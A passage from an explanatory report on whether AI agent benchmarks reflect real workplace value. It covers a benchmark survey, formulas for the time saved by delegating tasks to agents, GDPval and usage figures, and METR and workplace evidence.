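A much larger survey suggests that the gap they describe is common. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, labeled 522 prominent AI benchmarks by whether they claim to cover any of six organizational features of work:

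- activities that depend on each other
- information spread across different people
- limits on who may decide what
- timing and the order of steps
- conflicting interests
- conditions that change while the work is under way

Only 118 of the benchmarks, or 23 percent, claim to cover even one of these workplace features. Those that cover authority usually do so through a written policy, and those that cover spread-out information usually require the agent to reconcile documents. Almost none include work with colleagues.

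Barres and colleagues describe a human resources employee who has to determine some workers' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these people disagree, some of the information is confidential, and the deadline is close. A benchmark that puts all the correct facts in one folder would test only the calculation.

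The count relies on what benchmarks claim to test, so the share that actually test these features could be smaller. It also gives tests of pure mathematics, which aren't expected to involve colleagues, the same weight as tests of office work. The share among benchmarks of professional work alone would be more useful to an employer. The researchers come from Mercor and Copenhagen Business School, and Mercor publishes CoworkerBench, which is meant to fill this gap. Still, agents tested on CoworkerBench passed far fewer organizational checks than technical ones, which is a good reason not to assume that ability at one carries over to the other.

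### When delegating saves time

An agent doesn't have to do a whole job to be useful, or even succeed most of the time. If a task takes a professional *T* hours by hand, checking takes *r* hours and the work is usable with probability *p*, then OpenAI's formula for trying an agent once, without the agent's own working time, gives an expected time of

r + (1 − p) × T.

Delegating therefore saves time when *p* is greater than *r*/*T*. For a seven-hour task with one hour of checking, the agent has to succeed more than 14 percent of the time. If it succeeds half the time, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7, or 4.5 hours, which saves 2.5 hours.

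It is harder to save time by delegating short tasks. If a task takes 30 minutes and checking the agent's work takes 20, the agent has to succeed more than 67 percent of the time to save any. Projects in the Remote Labor Index took freelancers 29 hours on average. If checking took three hours, an agent that succeeded 41.3 percent of the time would cut the expected time per project to about 20 hours, even though it would fail most projects.

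If the professional in the seven-hour example could fix a failed deliverable in three hours instead of starting over, the expected time would be only 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2.5 hours. Pass-or-fail benchmark scores don't show how often a failed deliverable can be fixed rather than redone.

The agent's price reduces the saving. At $50 an hour, the 2.5 hours saved are worth $125. An agent that costs $33 per task, about the median cost of Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena's coding leaderboard, would use up about a quarter of that. It would then have to succeed 24 percent of the time to save money, rather than 14 percent.

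Mistakes that the check misses can cost far more. Let *d* be the increase in the chance that a serious mistake reaches the reader when the professional delegates, and *L* the hours it takes to put right. The expected time becomes

r + (1 − p) × T + d × L.

If the professional lets a serious mistake through 2 percent of the time on her own and 5 percent of the time with the agent, *d* is 3 percentage points. The agent saves her 2.5 hours per task, but it no longer saves time overall if the average mistake takes more than 83 hours to fix. That is a long time for correcting a wrong figure in a memo, but not if the director has already frozen hiring because of it. A second hour of checking that cut the error rate from 5 to 3 percent would be worthwhile if the average mistake took more than 50 hours to fix.

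Even a large time saving on delegated tasks may be a small share of the working week. Suppose 16 of the analyst's 40 working hours go to tasks like the ones in GDPval, and delegating them cuts that time by 36 percent, as in the seven-hour example. She saves 5.7 hours, or 14 percent of her week.

### OpenAI's own estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues considered three ways for a professional to use an agent on GDPval's tasks. She could use its work without checking it, try it once and then do the task by hand if necessary, or keep asking for new attempts before giving up. They concluded that agents could save time and money in all three cases, though they had cost figures only for OpenAI's models.

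Trying GPT-5 once cut the average time from 404 minutes to about 360. If every new attempt had the same 39 percent chance of success, a second try would lower the average to about 333 minutes, and retrying until an attempt succeeded would lower it to about 291.

But attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, GPT-5 would always succeed at 39 percent of the tasks and always fail at the rest. Allowing a second attempt would then raise the average time to about 429 minutes, which is longer than working without the agent. The true figure is probably in between, so the professional should ask for another attempt only if she has reason to think it will go better.

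Newer models win far more often, with GPT-5.5 at 84.9 percent. At that rate, and with the other figures unchanged, trying the agent once would take about 175 minutes and make the professional 2.3 times as fast. But even an agent that never failed would make her only 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes checking each deliverable. To save more time than that, agents would have to produce work that is quicker to check or that people trust enough to check less.

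### Benchmark gains and business use

If benchmark scores reflect usefulness, people should use a model more when its score improves. OpenAI tested this in its December 2026 study of business customers, which covered the releases of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. According to Newsroom America, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active user between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. The share of requests that went to the most capable models therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

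The study found a correlation of 0.34 between a department's gains on GDPval and growth in the share of its use going to the most capable models. With only 19 departments, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the result is compatible with either a strong link or none. OpenAI says that benchmarks don't account for everything that influences use.

Even a firmer correlation wouldn't show that higher scores cause people to use a model more. Engineers may hear about new models sooner and also do the tasks where developers improve models first. The study also measured proportional growth, which is easier to achieve from a low starting point. Going from 2 to 4 percent doubles a department's share, while going from 40 to 60 percent raises it by only half.

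Use of an agent can rise without its work getting better. An analyst who gets a bad memo and asks for it again three times sends four requests, when a good first memo would have needed only one. She may also use the agent because her employer told her to, or because it saves her time even though the finance director then has to correct the work.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues describe how people use Codex, OpenAI's platform for coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. In June, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. These figures don't measure the quality of the legal work, since a long, rambling draft adds more text than a short, clear one.

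Another, more informative finding is that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task estimated to take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in half a year. People who kept getting useless results would probably stop giving it such large tasks. But some users were surely just trying it out, and one such task is enough for a user to be counted.

### Tasks that need judgment

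Many benchmarks favor tasks with clear answers, but much professional work has none. A grader can check whether October spending was $18,000 under budget, but there is no clear answer to whether the director should freeze hiring, because that depends on what she expects next year and which risks she will accept.

In November, METR tested models on some work whose results are hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research. METR's researchers had models design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks with results that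 are easy to check, progress remained exponential.

Models are also improving on the harder kind of work. On designing tests, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year ago and rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently, a design can reach that bar and still not be one that METR's staff would use. These results cover only a few tasks from one field, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish. An employer can't infer from them how good an agent's advice on hiring would be, but they show that an agent can excel at checkable tasks and still produce plans that experts wouldn't use.

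OpenAI saw a similar gap. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how its researchers work with agents, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between benchmark results and real work. He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. He calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as those Google sees.

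Dividing a benchmark result by 33 would be unreliable, though. Naam's benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from a general index of ability, which may account for some of the gap. The companies' own tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than messiness, and researchers disagree about what the gap means. The gap is still much too large to ignore when using benchmark results to predict how long an agent can work on its own.

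### Evidence from workplaces

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the results of real work with and without agents. For budget memos, a company could count the corrections made after each memo went out, the hours people spent on it, and the decisions the director later had to reverse. So far, most published evidence on office work consists of usage figures and people's own estimates.

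In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), business users estimate that AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8 to 13 percent of an eight-hour day. But the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so such estimates could be far off in either direction. OpenAI's figures also come from people who chose to use the product or whose employers pay for it.

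Outsiders seldom see better data. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic when it wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Newsroom America describes the result as a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but readers can't check that figure. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it.

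The *Selling in the Wild* experiment measured a sales agent by revenue, which shows that direct measurement is possible. But few offices record whether a memo led to a good decision.

A small trial can show a company whether an agent is likely to save time, but it can easily miss rare, serious mistakes. Suppose a company gives an agent 20 typical seven-hour tasks, and professionals spend an hour checking each result and find ten usable. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, but even 27 percent is above the 14 percent needed to make up for the checking time. If 5 percent of the agent's results contained a serious mistake, though, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 20 did.
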